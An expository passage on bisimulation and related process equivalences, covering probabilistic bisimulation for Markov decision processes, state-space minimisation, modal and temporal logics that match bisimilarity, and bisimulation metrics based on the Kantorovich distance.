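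Others stop earlier, at failures equivalence. Suppose two processes run in lockstep, so that an action happens only if both can do it. Completed trace equivalence is not a congruence for this operation. The processes a.b + a.(b + c) and a.(b + c) have the same completed traces, but only the first can get stuck after a when it runs with a.c. Failures equivalence is the coarsest congruence for this operation contained in completed trace equivalence. No coarser one works because, if (σ, X) is a failure pair of only one of two processes, only that process can get stuck right after σ when run with a tester that does σ and then offers X. Bergstra, Klop and Olderog reached a similar result in their own algebra in *Readies and Failures in the Algebra of Communicating Processes*. Rocco De Nicola and Matthew Hennessy compared processes by which tests they may pass and which they must pass. Researchers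 widely accept this approach as realistic, according to *Fair Testing*. For finitely branching processes without internal steps, their equivalence is the same as failures equivalence.

Van Glabbeek replies, in defence of bisimilarity, that environments change. A proof that two systems are failures equivalent may be useless once someone puts them in a setting that can observe more, whereas it is hard to imagine a setting that separates bisimilar systems. For example, if some actions take priority over others, failures equivalence is no longer a congruence, but ready simulation and bisimilarity still are. *Failure Trace Semantics for a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (van Glabbeek, 2020) shows that trace and failures equivalence both stop being congruences once processes can have time-outs, and that failure trace equivalence is the coarsest congruence that refines either one.

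The objection about observers matters most when the observer can't see inside the system. Someone merging the states of a written model can read its transitions directly, and a finer equivalence only rules out some mergers. But someone who requires a program to be bisimilar to its specification may reject a correct program, because a harmless difference in when a choice happens is enough to break bisimilarity. Van Glabbeek holds that process theory should look for the equivalence that suits each application, not for a single "true" one.

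### Deciding all of them at once

A tool can also report which equivalences hold for a pair of processes, so that nobody has to choose one in advance. *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once* (2021) uses a single game to do this for the spectrum without internal steps. Bisping (2023), in *Linear-Time–Branching-Time Spectroscopy Accounting for Silent Steps*, extended the approach to equivalences that account for internal steps, ranging from a form of branching bisimilarity down to weak trace equivalence, which compares traces with the τ-steps left out.

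His version is an energy game. The attacker starts with a budget whose components cover abilities such as observing actions, testing several continuations of one state, and claiming that something can't happen. Her moves use up the budget, and she loses if it runs out. Each equivalence corresponds to a budget, and two processes are equivalent in that sense if she can't win with it. Without internal steps, for example, the budget for traces covers only observing actions, so she can't use it to separate a.b + a from a.b. She can separate them if the budget also lets her claim that nothing more happens after a. Solving the game shows which budgets are enough for her to win, and so which equivalences fail.

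Bisping gives an exponential running time and has built a prototype tool. A polynomial algorithm is unlikely, because the game also decides weak trace equivalence, which is PSPACE-hard.

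## Bisimulation in probabilistic systems and Markov decision processes

In a labelled transition system, a state either has an a-arrow into a given block or has none. When arrows carry probabilities, we instead compare states by their probability of moving into each block. An early form of this comparison concerns Markov chains, which are MDPs with a single action and no rewards.

In *Finite Markov Chains* (1960), John Kemeny and Laurie Snell asked when we can merge the states of a chain and still have a Markov chain. A chain is lumpable for a partition if, for every starting distribution, the sequence of blocks it visits is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities don't depend on that distribution. Their condition for lumpability is that all states in a block have the same total probability of moving into any given block. Dean and Givan later required the same of a quotient.

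The colleague's three-state machine shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the operator runs a good machine and repairs a worn one, and repairs always work on the left bearing but only half the time on the right. An observer sees only "good" or "worn". After the sequence good, worn, either bearing is equally likely to be the worn one, so the machine returns to good with probability 3/4. After good, worn, worn, the right bearing must be the worn one, so the probability is 1/2. The probability of returning to good therefore depends on earlier observations as well as the current block.

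Some mergers work only from certain starting states. Suppose repairing left wear never succeeds and leaves the wear on the left or the right with probability 1/2 each. Repairing right wear succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the wear on either side with probability 1/4 each. If the machine starts good, any wear is always equally likely to be on either side, so a worn machine returns to good with probability 1/4 at every step. If it starts with left wear, the first repair cannot succeed. Peng (1996) calls such chains weakly lumpable, and reports that a necessary and sufficient condition published in 1982 turned out to be wrong. Bisimulation uses the strict version, which must hold wherever the process starts.

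### Comparing classes of states

Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended the condition to systems in which each action available in a state has one probability distribution over next states. Let P(C | s, a) be the total probability of entering the set C from state s under action a. An equivalence relation E is a probabilistic bisimulation if, whenever E relates s and t, P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every action a and every equivalence class C of E. An unavailable action has probability 0 of entering any class. Deng and Feng, in *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence*, give an elementary proof that, for finite systems of this kind, bisimilarity coincides with a simple form of testing equivalence.

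Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig (2003) gave the version for MDPs, building on the 1997 work of Dean and Givan. An equivalence relation E on the states of an MDP is a bisimulation if, whenever it pairs s with t, every action a satisfies

- R(s, a) = R(t, a), and
- P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every equivalence class C of E.

*Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup) also allows random rewards and requires s and t to have the same reward distribution for each action. This separates more states than is needed to preserve values, because values depend only on the average reward.

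Adding a fourth state, "new", to the colleague's model shows why the definition compares classes. Running a new machine earns 15, and the machine either stays new or wears its left bearing, each with probability 1/2. Repairing a new machine earns nothing and leaves it new. Running a good machine also earns 15, but the machine stays good with probability 1/2 and wears each bearing with probability 1/4. The new and good machines therefore have different probabilities of moving to each of the four states. But if repairs always work, the classes {good, new} and {left, right} form a bisimulation, because running either machine leads to each class with probability 1/2.

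Castro and colleagues call two states trajectory equivalent if every fixed sequence of actions gives them the same probabilities for every finite sequence of rewards and states. This is stricter than bisimilarity because it compares the exact states visited. Corresponding states in two separate copies of the same MDP would count as different merely because they have different names.

The classes in the definition depend on which states we count as equivalent. As before, we can resolve this apparent circularity by taking the largest relation that satisfies the definition. To combine two bisimulations E and F, we pair s with u whenever a chain of pairs from E or F connects them. Each class of the new relation is a union of classes of E and also a union of classes of F. States paired by E or F therefore have the same probability of moving into each new class, and so do states at the two ends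 of a chain. The same construction works for any number of bisimulations, so there is a largest one, which we again call bisimilarity.

### The condition in terms of couplings

Couplings give another way to compare two next-state distributions, without referring to classes. A coupling of distributions p and q is a joint distribution over pairs of states whose marginals are p and q. Baier calls it a weight function in *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Testing Probabilistic Bisimulation and Simulation*. An equivalence relation E satisfies the transition condition exactly when, for every pair (s, t) in E and every action, the next-state distributions of s and t have a coupling that gives positive probability only to pairs in E.

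For the states good and new under the action run, such a coupling gives probability 1/2 to (good, new), 1/4 to (left, left) and 1/4 to (right, left). Adding the probabilities of pairs with the same first state gives the next-state distribution for good, and doing the same with the second state gives the one for new.

The proof has two directions:

- Suppose the coupling exists. The first entry of a pair in E is in a class C exactly when the second is. So p(C) and q(C) both equal the probability that the coupling gives to pairs inside C.
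- Suppose p(C) = q(C) for every class. For u and v in the same class C with p(C) > 0, give the pair (u, v) the probability p(u)q(v)/p(C), and give all other pairs 0. Summing over v gives p(u)q(C)/p(C) = p(u), and summing over u gives q(v) in the same way.

Baier turns the search for a coupling into a flow problem, in which one litre of water enters a network of pipes. A pipe of capacity p(u) leads to each state u, a pipe leads from u to a copy of v whenever the relation contains (u, v), and a pipe of capacity q(v) leads from that copy to the drain. The coupling exists exactly when the whole litre can reach the drain.

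The coupling definition works for any relation, including one between the states of two different models. It also gives a probabilistic form of simulation, where the relation need not be an equivalence and so may have no equivalence classes to compare. Baier's definitions allow a state to have several distributions for the same action, and the other state must match each of them with one of its own. If every distribution puts all its probability on a single state, the definitions reduce to ordinary simulation and bisimulation. Bisimulation metrics also use couplings, but assign a distance to each pair of states.

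### Why values and optimal policies carry over

Value iteration gives a short proof that bisimilar states have the same optimal value. Start with V₀(s) = 0 for every state and let

V_{k+1}(s) = max_a [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_u P(u | s, a) V_k(u) ].

We show by induction that V_k(s) = V_k(t) for all k whenever s and t are bisimilar. This holds for k = 0. Suppose it holds for k. Then V_k has a single value on each class C, which we write V_k(C), and we can group the sum by classes:

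Σ_u P(u | s, a) V_k(u) = Σ_C P(C | s, a) V_k(C).

If s and t are bisimilar, then P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) and R(s, a) = R(t, a) for every class C and action a. The expression in brackets is therefore the same in both states for each action, and so is its maximum over actions, V_{k+1}. Since V_k converges to V∗, s and t have the same optimal value. Taking the limit inside the brackets also shows that each action has the same value in both states, so the same actions are optimal.

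Value iteration on the quotient MDP performs exactly the grouped calculation above, so its optimal value at the class of s is V∗(s).

Let σ be an optimal policy of the quotient, and let π be the policy of the original MDP that takes in each state the action σ takes in that state's class. Repeating the induction with these actions in place of the maximum shows that the value of π at s equals the value of σ at the class of s. Since σ is optimal, that value is V∗(s), so π is optimal.

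*Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, by Even-Dar and Mansour, uses a variant of this argument. It starts value iteration on the original model from the values computed in the reduced one and bounds how much the first sweep changes them. With an exact bisimulation, the first sweep changes nothing, so these values already solve the original model's equations.

The result holds for optimal policies and for policies that treat bisimilar states alike, but not for every policy. In the three-state model with reliable repairs, a policy could run the machine when it is good, repair it when it is left-worn and keep running it when it is right-worn. Under this policy with γ = 1/2, the right-worn state has value 6 and the left-worn state about 11.5, although the two are bisimilar.

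### Finding the smallest model

Dean and Givan's minimisation algorithm is partition refinement with probabilities. It starts by grouping states that have the same reward for every action. It then looks for blocks B and C and an action a such that the states of C have different probabilities of entering B under a, and splits C into groups of states that have the same probability. It repeats this step until no such blocks remain, at which point the partition is the coarsest bisimulation.

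Take the four-state machine and let repairs of the right bearing work half the time.

| Blocks | Reason for the next split |
|---|---|
| {good, new}, {left, right} | repair enters {good, new} with probability 1 from left and 1/2 from right |
| {good, new}, {left}, {right} | run enters {left} with probability 1/4 from good and 1/2 from new |
| {good}, {new}, {left}, {right} | none |

If repairs were reliable, the algorithm would have stopped at the first row. The faulty repair also separates the states good and new, although the effects of running or repairing in those states have not changed.

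As in transition systems, no split separates bisimilar states, because they have the same probability of entering any union of bisimilarity classes.

Each split adds at least one block, so there are fewer splits than blocks in the final partition. Dean and Givan also count the stability checks. Splitting other blocks doesn't affect whether one block is stable with respect to another, so the algorithm checks each pair at most once. It considers at most twice as many blocks as the final partition has, so the number of checks grows at most with the square of that partition's size. Baier's algorithm for an explicit list of transitions takes time proportional to n²m for n states and m transitions, because it makes at most n passes, each taking time proportional to nm. Her simulation test, which relies on the flow problem, has a time bound proportional to n⁵m².

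These counts treat a split as a single step, which understates the work when there are too many states to list. In a factored MDP, a state is an assignment of values to variables, and the model gives the probability of each variable's next value in terms of a few others. A logical formula then describes each block. One of Dean and Givan's examples has three yes-or-no variables A, B and C, with a reward of 1 when A is true. If A is false, its chance of becoming true depends on B. B is true at the next step with probability 0.7 whatever the current state, and C affects neither A nor B. Minimisation reduces the eight states to three blocks: "A", "not A and B", and "not A and not B".

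Finding the coarsest partition of a factored MDP is NP-hard, even when the answer has a short description. The hard part is keeping the formulas that describe the partition in their simplest form. An algorithm that never simplifies them can run in time polynomial in the size of its output, but that output may be much longer than necessary.

We can reduce computation by splitting more than necessary. Dean and Givan prove that the reduced model still gives optimal policies as long as every split separates at least the states it must. For example, we could allow only partitions that drop whole variables. In Dean and Givan's example, this means dropping C and keeping A and B, which leaves four blocks instead of three. They show that state-space abstraction, an existing planning method, produces the same partitions as minimisation restricted in this way. Other planning algorithms are also minimisation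 with a rule that splits more than necessary.

### Guessing a coin

Trace equivalence is coarser than bisimilarity, so it can merge more states, but it doesn't preserve optimal values in MDPs because an agent that sees the state can react to it.

Two models describe a game in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly guessing how a coin lands. In the seen-coin model, the coin lands before the guess and the agent sees it. In the late-coin model, the coin lands after the guess. In both, the agent earns nothing on the first step, whatever it does, and the game ends after the guess.

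| Model | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seen coin | start | either | 0 | H or T, probability 1/2 each |
| seen coin | H | heads | 1 | end |
| seen coin | H | tails | 0 | end |
| seen coin | T | heads | 0 | end |
| seen coin | T | tails | 1 | end |
| late coin | start | either | 0 | U |
| late coin | U | either | 1 or 0, probability 1/2 each | end |

For any sequence of actions fixed in advance, the rewards in both models are 0, then 1 or 0 with probability 1/2 each, then 0 forever. The two start states are therefore trace equivalent if a trace records only rewards.

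The two start states have different optimal values. In the seen-coin model, the agent guesses heads in H and tails in T, so both states have value 1 and the start has value γ. In the late-coin model, either guess earns 1/2 on average, so the start has value γ/2. Bisimulation separates the two start states because H, T and U have different rewards for the same guesses, so only the seen-coin start can reach the class of H.

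A trace can also record labels, so that an observer can tell H from U. Castro and colleagues label each state with its rewards for all actions and compare the probabilities of label sequences, again for fixed sequences of actions. This distinguishes the coin models but is still weaker than bisimilarity. In their counterexample, s gives reward 0 and moves to t₁ or t₂ with probability 1/2 each. Both give reward 1, and then t₁ moves to a state that gives reward 1 forever and t₂ to one that gives reward 2 forever. The other start state, s′, moves to a single state t′, which gives reward 1 and then moves to one of these two states with probability 1/2 each. The label sequences have the same probabilities from s and s′, but t′ is bisimilar to neither t₁ nor t₂, so s and s′ are not bisimilar.

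This example has only one action, so learning early which income is coming is useless, and s and s′ have the same value even though bisimulation distinguishes them. The distinction matters if the agent can choose to end the process. Let γ = 1/2 and add a second action, which pays 2.5 and ends the process in t₁, t₂ and t′, and does the same as the first action in all other states. Continuing is worth 2 from t₁, 3 from t₂ and 2.5 from t′. From s, the agent can take the payment in t₁ and continue in t₂, so s is worth ½ · 2.75 = 1.375, while s′ is worth only 1.25. For every fixed sequence of actions, the label sequences from s and s′ still have the same probabilities.

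Castro and colleagues repeat the trajectory comparison, using the classes from each round as the labels for the next, and prove that the partition this converges to is bisimilarity. No fixed number of rounds is enough for every MDP. Castro and colleagues also conjecture that a similar analysis applies to policies that depend on the state, but leave this for future work.

### Matching names and exact numbers

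Bisimulation compares the rewards of actions with the same name in two states. In the seen-coin model, exchanging the words "heads" and "tails" turns H into T and T into H, and both states have value 1. They are not bisimilar, though, because heads has reward 1 in H and 0 in T, so the smallest quotient keeps them separate. MDP homomorphisms remove the same-name restriction by allowing action names to change from state to state.

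Bisimulation also requires the numbers to agree exactly. If the right-bearing repair fails once in a thousand times, the two worn states cannot be merged, even though the value of the right-worn state falls only from 12 to about 11.993. When the probabilities are estimated from data, two states that really behave alike will almost never have exactly equal estimates, so minimisation may merge nothing.

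One remedy is to tolerate small differences. Dean and colleagues, in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, use partitions whose blocks need only be homogeneous up to a tolerance ε. A larger ε gives a smaller model and a less reliable policy.

Merging two states can cause a large loss even if their probabilities of moving to each block differ only slightly. Even-Dar and Mansour give an example in which two states each move to n next states, with probability 1/n each, and have no next state in common. No block's probability differs by more than 1/n, so a tolerance of 1/n allows merging the two states. But one leads to a large reward forever and the other to nothing, so an optimal policy of the reduced model can be arbitrarily bad in the original. If the sum of the differences over all blocks is at most ε and rewards agree,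 the loss is at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ), where V_max is the largest possible value.

With a tolerance of ε, there may also be no single coarsest partition. Suppose three states return to themselves forever and give rewards of 0, ε and 2ε. The middle state can share a block with either of the others, but all three can't share one, so two different partitions are equally small. Even-Dar and Mansour prove that finding the smallest approximate model is NP-hard even when the MDP is given as an explicit table. Graded distances avoid the choice of blocks by assigning a number to each pair of states.

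## Logics that match bisimulation and the specifications a quotient keeps

Exact bisimulation preserves optimal values, but many people who merge states want to check a specification, such as "a customer who has paid can always get coffee", on the smaller model. To know whether the answer carries over to the original model, we need a precise language for specifications and a proof that bisimilar states satisfy the same ones.

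### Hennessy-Milner logic

The standard language for labelled transition systems bears the names of Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner. In the version that Montesi, Peressotti and Rademaker (2026) use in *Hennessy-Milner Logic in CSLib, the Lean Computer Science Library*, a formula is one of the following:

- true or false,
- φ ∧ ψ (both hold) or φ ∨ ψ (at least one holds),
- ⟨a⟩φ, which holds in a state if some a-arrow leads from it to a state where φ holds, or
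- [a]φ, which holds in a state if every a-arrow from it leads to a state where φ holds.

A state with no a-arrows satisfies [a]φ for every φ. The logic needs no symbol for negation, because swapping true with false, ∧ with ∨ and ⟨a⟩ with [a] throughout a formula negates it.

The formula [coin](⟨tea⟩true ∧ ⟨coffee⟩true) separates the two drinks machines. It means that after every coin, both tea and coffee are possible, which is true at A0 and false at B0.

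Replacing [coin] with ⟨coin⟩ gives another formula that separates the machines. This formula describes how the attacker wins the bisimulation game, and each half of its conjunction corresponds to one of the defender's possible replies. More generally, if there are finitely many actions and labels, the defender can survive m rounds exactly when the two states agree on all formulas with at most m nested modalities (Otto, 2026, *Invariance and Expressiveness*).

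If every state in a system has finitely many a-arrows for each action a, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas. This is the Hennessy-Milner theorem, and Montesi and colleagues checked its proof with the proof assistant Lean.

In every system, bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas. The proof is by induction on the formula. Suppose s and t are bisimilar and s satisfies ⟨a⟩φ. Then s has an a-arrow to some s′ where φ holds, and t has an a-arrow to some t′ bisimilar to s′. Since φ is shorter than ⟨a⟩φ, the induction hypothesis applies and φ holds at t′ too, so t satisfies ⟨a⟩φ. The case of [a]φ uses the matching condition in the other direction.

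For the other half, we show that the relation "satisfies the same formulas" is a bisimulation. Suppose s and t satisfy the same formulas and s has an a-arrow to s′, but no a-arrow from t leads to a state that satisfies the same formulas as s′. Let t₁, …, tₙ be the states that t can reach by one a-arrow. For each tᵢ there is a formula φᵢ that holds at s′ and fails at tᵢ. Then ⟨a⟩(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) holds at s and fails at t, which contradicts the assumption.

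The argument needs n to be finite, since a formula can't contain infinitely many parts. In the earlier example, s and t both have arrows to chains of every finite length, but only t has an arrow to the loop. A formula with k nested modalities can't distinguish the loop from a chain of k or more steps, so s and t satisfy the same formulas without being bisimilar. Formulas with infinite conjunctions would distinguish them. The theorem also holds under a weaker condition than finiteness, which logicians call modal saturation: if each finite subset of a set of formulas holds at some a-successor of a state, then one a-successor satisfies the whole set. The state s fails this condition because some chain is long enough for any given finite number of steps, but no chain is long enough for all of them.

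If states carry labels, the logic needs a basic formula for each label. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (2026) extends the machine-checked theorem to this case.

Weaker logics match weaker equivalences. If we remove negation, and therefore [a], the logic matches simulation equivalence. The formula [a]⟨b⟩true separates a.b from a.b + a, but no formula built only from true, ∧ and ⟨a⟩ does. If we also replace ∧ with ∨, the logic matches trace equivalence.

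### Formulas with probabilities

Larsen and Skou studied systems in which each action has one probability distribution over next states. They replaced ⟨a⟩φ with ⟨a⟩ₚφ, which holds if action a leads to a state satisfying φ with probability at least p. Their logic also contains true, negation and conjunction, and they proved that two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas. For an MDP, we add basic formulas for the rewards.

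If the repair of the right bearing fails once in a thousand times, the formula ⟨repair⟩₁(running earns 15) holds in the left-worn state and fails in the right-worn one. However small the chance of failure, a formula with a high enough threshold distinguishes the two states. Real-valued logics, in which a formula has a numerical value in each state, avoid this sensitivity and lead to bisimulation metrics.

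Josée Desharnais, Abbas Edalat and Prakash Panangaden showed that the logic doesn't need negation to match bisimilarity, even when the state space is continuous. For example, suppose one process does a, after which b is always possible. Another does a, after which b is possible with probability 1/2 and otherwise the process stops. Without probabilities, we need negation to detect the possible stop, because we have to express that b can be impossible after a. With probabilities, ⟨a⟩₁⟨b⟩₁true distinguishes the processes without negation, because any chance that b is impossible lowers the chance that it is possible.

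Bernardo and Miculan (2016) proved in *Disjunctive Probabilistic Modal Logic is Enough for Bisimilarity on Reactive Probabilistic Systems* that disjunction can replace conjunction, still without negation. Suppose that after a, process P offers both b and c with probability 1/2 and otherwise stops, while process Q offers only b or only c, with probability 1/2 each. P and Q have the same trace probabilities. The formula ⟨a⟩ₚ(⟨b⟩₁true ∧ ⟨c⟩₁true) with p = 1/2 holds only for P. With ∨ instead of ∧ and p raised to 1, it holds only for Q. Raising a probability bound often turns a conjunctive formula that separates two states into a disjunctive one that also separates them.

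### Properties of whole runs

A Hennessy-Milner formula describes only a fixed number of steps, so no single formula can express "the machine never gets stuck" for every system, but a temporal logic formula can. The temporal logic CTL* describes infinite runs with the operators X (at the next step), F (eventually), G (always) and U (until), and adds E for "some run from this state" and A for "every run from this state". Its fragment CTL requires one temporal operator directly after each E or A. For example, AG EF good means that from every state the machine can reach, it can reach a state labelled "good".

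Browne, Clarke and Grumberg (1988) proved that bisimilar states of finite systems satisfy the same CTL* formulas. If s and t are bisimilar, we can match any run from s with a run from t, one transition at a time, so that the states at each step are bisimilar. The result then follows by induction on formulas.

They also proved that for every finite system there is a CTL formula that holds exactly in the finite systems bisimilar to it. For the factory that alternates between running and stopped shifts, this formula is

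running ∧ AG((running → AX stopped) ∧ (stopped → AX running)),

if every state has exactly one of the two labels and at least one outgoing arrow. In general, the construction uses the fact that if two states are not bisimilar, the trees of their possible futures differ at some finite depth. A CTL formula can describe each tree down to that depth, and this identifies the state even when others have the same label. It follows that whenever a CTL* formula separates two finite systems, some CTL formula does too, although CTL* can express properties that CTL cannot.

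The modal μ-calculus is stronger than both. It adds fixed points to modal logic. The formula μZ.(p ∨ ⟨a⟩Z) stands for the smallest set Z that contains every state where p holds and every state with an a-arrow into Z. These are the states from which a-steps can lead to a state where p holds. The formula νZ.(p ∧ ⟨a⟩⟨a⟩Z) stands for the largest set Z in which every state satisfies p and can reach Z in two a-steps. It holds at a state if some infinite run of a-steps from there satisfies p at every even step, which CTL* cannot express. Blumensath and Wolf (2019) note in *Bisimulation Invariant Monadic-Second Order Logic in the Finite* that bisimilar states satisfy the same μ-calculus formulas in all systems, including infinite ones, which can be shown by induction.

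### Choice and chance together

PCTL replaces the E and A of CTL with bounds on the probability that a run has some property. For example, a formula can require that the machine breaks down within ten steps with probability at most 0.01. PCTL* extends PCTL as CTL* extends CTL. On Markov chains, two states satisfy the same PCTL formulas exactly when they are bisimilar.

When a model has choices as well as chance, a PCTL formula must hold whatever rule makes the choices. Bisimilar states still satisfy the same formulas, but states that satisfy the same formulas may not be bisimilar. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) gives a counterexample in which unnamed options lead from states s and r to three final states x, y and z with different labels. The last column of the table gives the expected reward if x, y and z have rewards of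 4, 0 and 3.

| Option | Available in | x | y | z | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s and r | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | s and r | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | r only | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

The third option doesn't change the highest or lowest probability of reaching any set of final states. PCTL and PCTL* depend only on these extremes here, so s and r satisfy the same formulas. But they are not bisimilar, even if the agent may choose between options at random. An equal mixture of options 1 and 2 reaches x with probability 0.4, as option 3 does, but reaches y with probability 0.35 instead of 0.3.

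The best choice is worth 2.5 in r and only 2.4 in s, so PCTL equivalence does not preserve optimal values. Larsen and Skou's logic avoids this problem in an MDP because the options have action names, which lets the logic describe each one separately.

In such models, PCTL* can distinguish states that PCTL cannot. Suppose that x repeats itself with probability 0.6 and z with probability 0.5, that both otherwise move to a fourth state, and that y always moves there. The chance of being in x or z at both of the next two steps is at most 0.38 from s, but 0.39 from r under option 3. A PCTL* formula can state this bound, while PCTL cannot combine two conditions on the same run, and s and r remain PCTL equivalent.

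Song and colleagues define coarser bisimulations that match PCTL and PCTL* exactly. These suit someone who only wants to check such formulas on the smallest possible model, but not someone who wants to maximise an expected payoff.

If the state space is also continuous, even the definition of bisimulation is contentious. *Bisimulations for Nondeterministic Labeled Markov Processes* (D'Argenio, Sánchez Terraf and Wolovick, 2010) compares three definitions and shows that they differ in general. It matches one of them to a logic that contains countably infinite disjunctions.

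### Which specifications survive merging

Every state is bisimilar to its class in the bisimulation quotient. A specification in Hennessy-Milner logic, CTL* or the μ-calculus is therefore true of the quotient exactly when it is true of the original, as long as the quotient respects the labels the specification uses. The same holds for PCTL and the quotient of a probabilistic system.

Two theorems show that, within two much more expressive languages, bisimulation preserves no other properties. First-order logic can quantify over individual states and express that two of them are the same. Johan van Benthem proved that any first-order property of states that never distinguishes bisimilar states is equivalent to a formula of modal logic (Hennessy-Milner logic with labels). *When do modal definability and preservation theorems transfer to the finite?* (2026) states this theorem together with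 Eric Rosen's version, in which both the assumption and the conclusion concern only finite systems. Rosen needed a different proof because some first-order formulas respect bisimilarity among finite systems but not among infinite ones. No algorithm can decide for every first-order formula whether it respects bisimilarity, but every specification written in modal logic does.

Monadic second-order logic can also quantify over sets of states. David Janin and Igor Walukiewicz proved that the μ-calculus can express exactly the monadic second-order properties that never distinguish bisimilar states. The version of this theorem for finite systems was still open in 2019. The original proof doesn't apply to properties that respect bisimilarity only among finite systems, because it unrolls a system into a tree, which is infinite if the system has a cycle. Blumensath and Wolf proved the finite version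 for some restricted classes of systems.

### What merging loses

Every system is bisimilar to its unrolling into a tree, and also to a tree in which every branch has several copies. A specification that respects bisimilarity therefore cannot depend on whether a process returns to the same state or on how many identical successors a state has. It can still depend on whether the process returns to a state with the same label or the same behaviour.

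Merging can also lose information about how a state was reached, because bisimulation compares only outgoing arrows. One of two merged states may be reachable from a faulty state while the other is not. Otto describes a two-way bisimulation, which also matches incoming arrows, and a corresponding logic with backward modalities.

Stutter bisimulation also does not preserve "next". "After a running state, the next state may be stopped" holds throughout the factory model with one step per shift, but fails in most hours of the hourly model. "Running until stopped" holds at every running state of both. Browne and colleagues showed that CTL* formulas without X, the "next" operator, are preserved if matching runs can be divided into matching finite blocks. This requirement rules out the factory that may keep running forever, for which "eventually stopped" fails. They also argue for avoiding X when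 several processes run together, because it refers to the next step of the whole system, which may not involve the process in question.

Losing the number of identical successors matters most for goals. Let Hₙ be a workshop with n identical lit lamps. It has an "inspect" arrow to each lamp and an "install" arrow to Hₙ₊₁, and each lamp has a "back" arrow to Hₙ. All workshops with at least one lamp are bisimilar, and so are all the lamps. Their quotient has one workshop state, with an install arrow to itself and an inspect arrow to a single lamp. The quotient preserves "some lamp is lit" and "every lamp is lit", but not "at least three lamps are lit". It also can't preserve a utility function equal to the number of lamps, which would have to assign 1, 2, 3 and so on to the same state. Adding probabilities doesn't recover the number. If inspecting picks a lamp uniformly at random, each lamp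 has probability 1/n, but the quotient merges the lamps and keeps only their total probability, which is always 1.

Otto's counting bisimulation would distinguish the workshops. In its game, the attacker picks a finite set of successors, the defender must answer with a set of the same size, and play continues from a pair of states, one from each set. The matching logic has formulas that require at least k successors to satisfy φ. Ordinary bisimulation can distinguish the workshops by their number of lamps only if the labels include that number. With a reward of n for each step spent in Hₙ, no two workshops merge. If the goal is only to have at least three lamps, a label for that condition is enough, and H₃ and all later workshops still merge. A reward of 1 for each installation is the same in every workshop, so merging them preserves goals based on that reward but loses the number of lamps.

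## Bisimulation metrics

Bisimulation separates two states whose probabilities differ by one part in a thousand, just as it separates two states with nothing in common. Having probabilities within ε of each other is not a transitive relation, so a tolerance of ε may leave no single coarsest partition. *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems* (Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues, 1999) recounts that this lack of transitivity led Jou and Smolka to propose in 1990 that nearness should be a distance. The triangle inequality then only requires that two states within ε of a third are within 2ε of each other.

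### Formulas with numerical values

Josée Desharnais, Vineet Gupta, Radha Jagadeesan and Prakash Panangaden derived a distance from logic. In Larsen and Skou's logic a formula either holds in a state or fails there. In the real-valued logic, a formula f has a value f(s) between 0 and 1 in each state s. In the version that Panangaden gives, the formulas are

- 1, which has the value 1 in every state,
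- max(f, g),
- h(f), where h is any function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] that never enlarges a difference, such as h(x) = 1 − x, and
- ⟨a⟩f, whose value in s is γ Σ_u P(u | s, a) f(u), the discounted average of f after action a.

The distance between two states is the largest difference between a formula's values at the two states (strictly, the supremum, since there are infinitely many formulas). It is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar.

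In the worn-bearings example, let "running earns 15" have the value 1 in the good state and 0 in the worn ones. If repairs to the right bearing fail once in a thousand times, ⟨repair⟩(running earns 15) has the value γ in the left-worn state and 0.999γ in the right-worn state. These values differ by only 0.001γ, whereas the yes-or-no formula with threshold 1 held in the left-worn state and failed in the right-worn state.

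The discount gives earlier differences more weight. Suppose one process can do an action a with probability p and another with probability q, and both then stop. Desharnais and colleagues, who write c for the discount, set the distance between them to c|p − q|. If each process must first do another action b, the distance is c²|p − q|. Desharnais and colleagues also allow c = 1, which gives a difference the same weight however late it appears.

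The metric was motivated by the question of when one component can stand in for another. The motivating example is a part of a Lucent telephone switching system that detects faulty connections and behaves correctly with very high probability, though not always. The metric has a property corresponding to congruence. If we replace two components that run in parallel with components at distances ε₁ and ε₂ from them, the new system is at most ε₁ + ε₂ from the original.

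The logic defines the distance through infinitely many formulas, which is inconvenient for calculation. Franck van Breugel and James Worrell instead used a fixed point, in which the distance between two states depends on the distances between their possible next states. This definition gives the same distances as the logic, and they showed that calculating them takes polynomial time for finite systems. The fixed point requires a way to turn distances between states into distances between probability distributions.

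### The cost of moving probability

The Kantorovich distance does this. Imagine a distribution p as a pile of sand spread over the states, and q as a hole of the same total volume. Moving one unit of sand from state u to state v costs d(u, v). A coupling λ of p and q is a transport plan, in which λ(u, v) is the amount that goes from u to v. The Kantorovich distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

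K_d(p, q) = min over couplings λ of Σ_{u,v} λ(u, v) d(u, v).

There is a second formula for the same number, called the dual form:

K_d(p, q) = max over f of Σ_u (p(u) − q(u)) f(u),

where f ranges over functions on states with f(u) − f(v) ≤ d(u, v) for all u and v. No such f can give more than the cost of a plan λ, because the marginals of λ are p and q, and so

Σ_u p(u)f(u) − Σ_v q(v)f(v) = Σ_{u,v} λ(u, v)(f(u) − f(v)) ≤ Σ_{u,v} λ(u, v) d(u, v).

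The optimal function and the optimal transport plan give the same number, by a theorem of linear programming. Ferns (2007), in *State-Similarity Metrics for Continuous Markov Decision Processes*, complains that the distance has many names and lists nine others, including Wasserstein and earth mover's distance.

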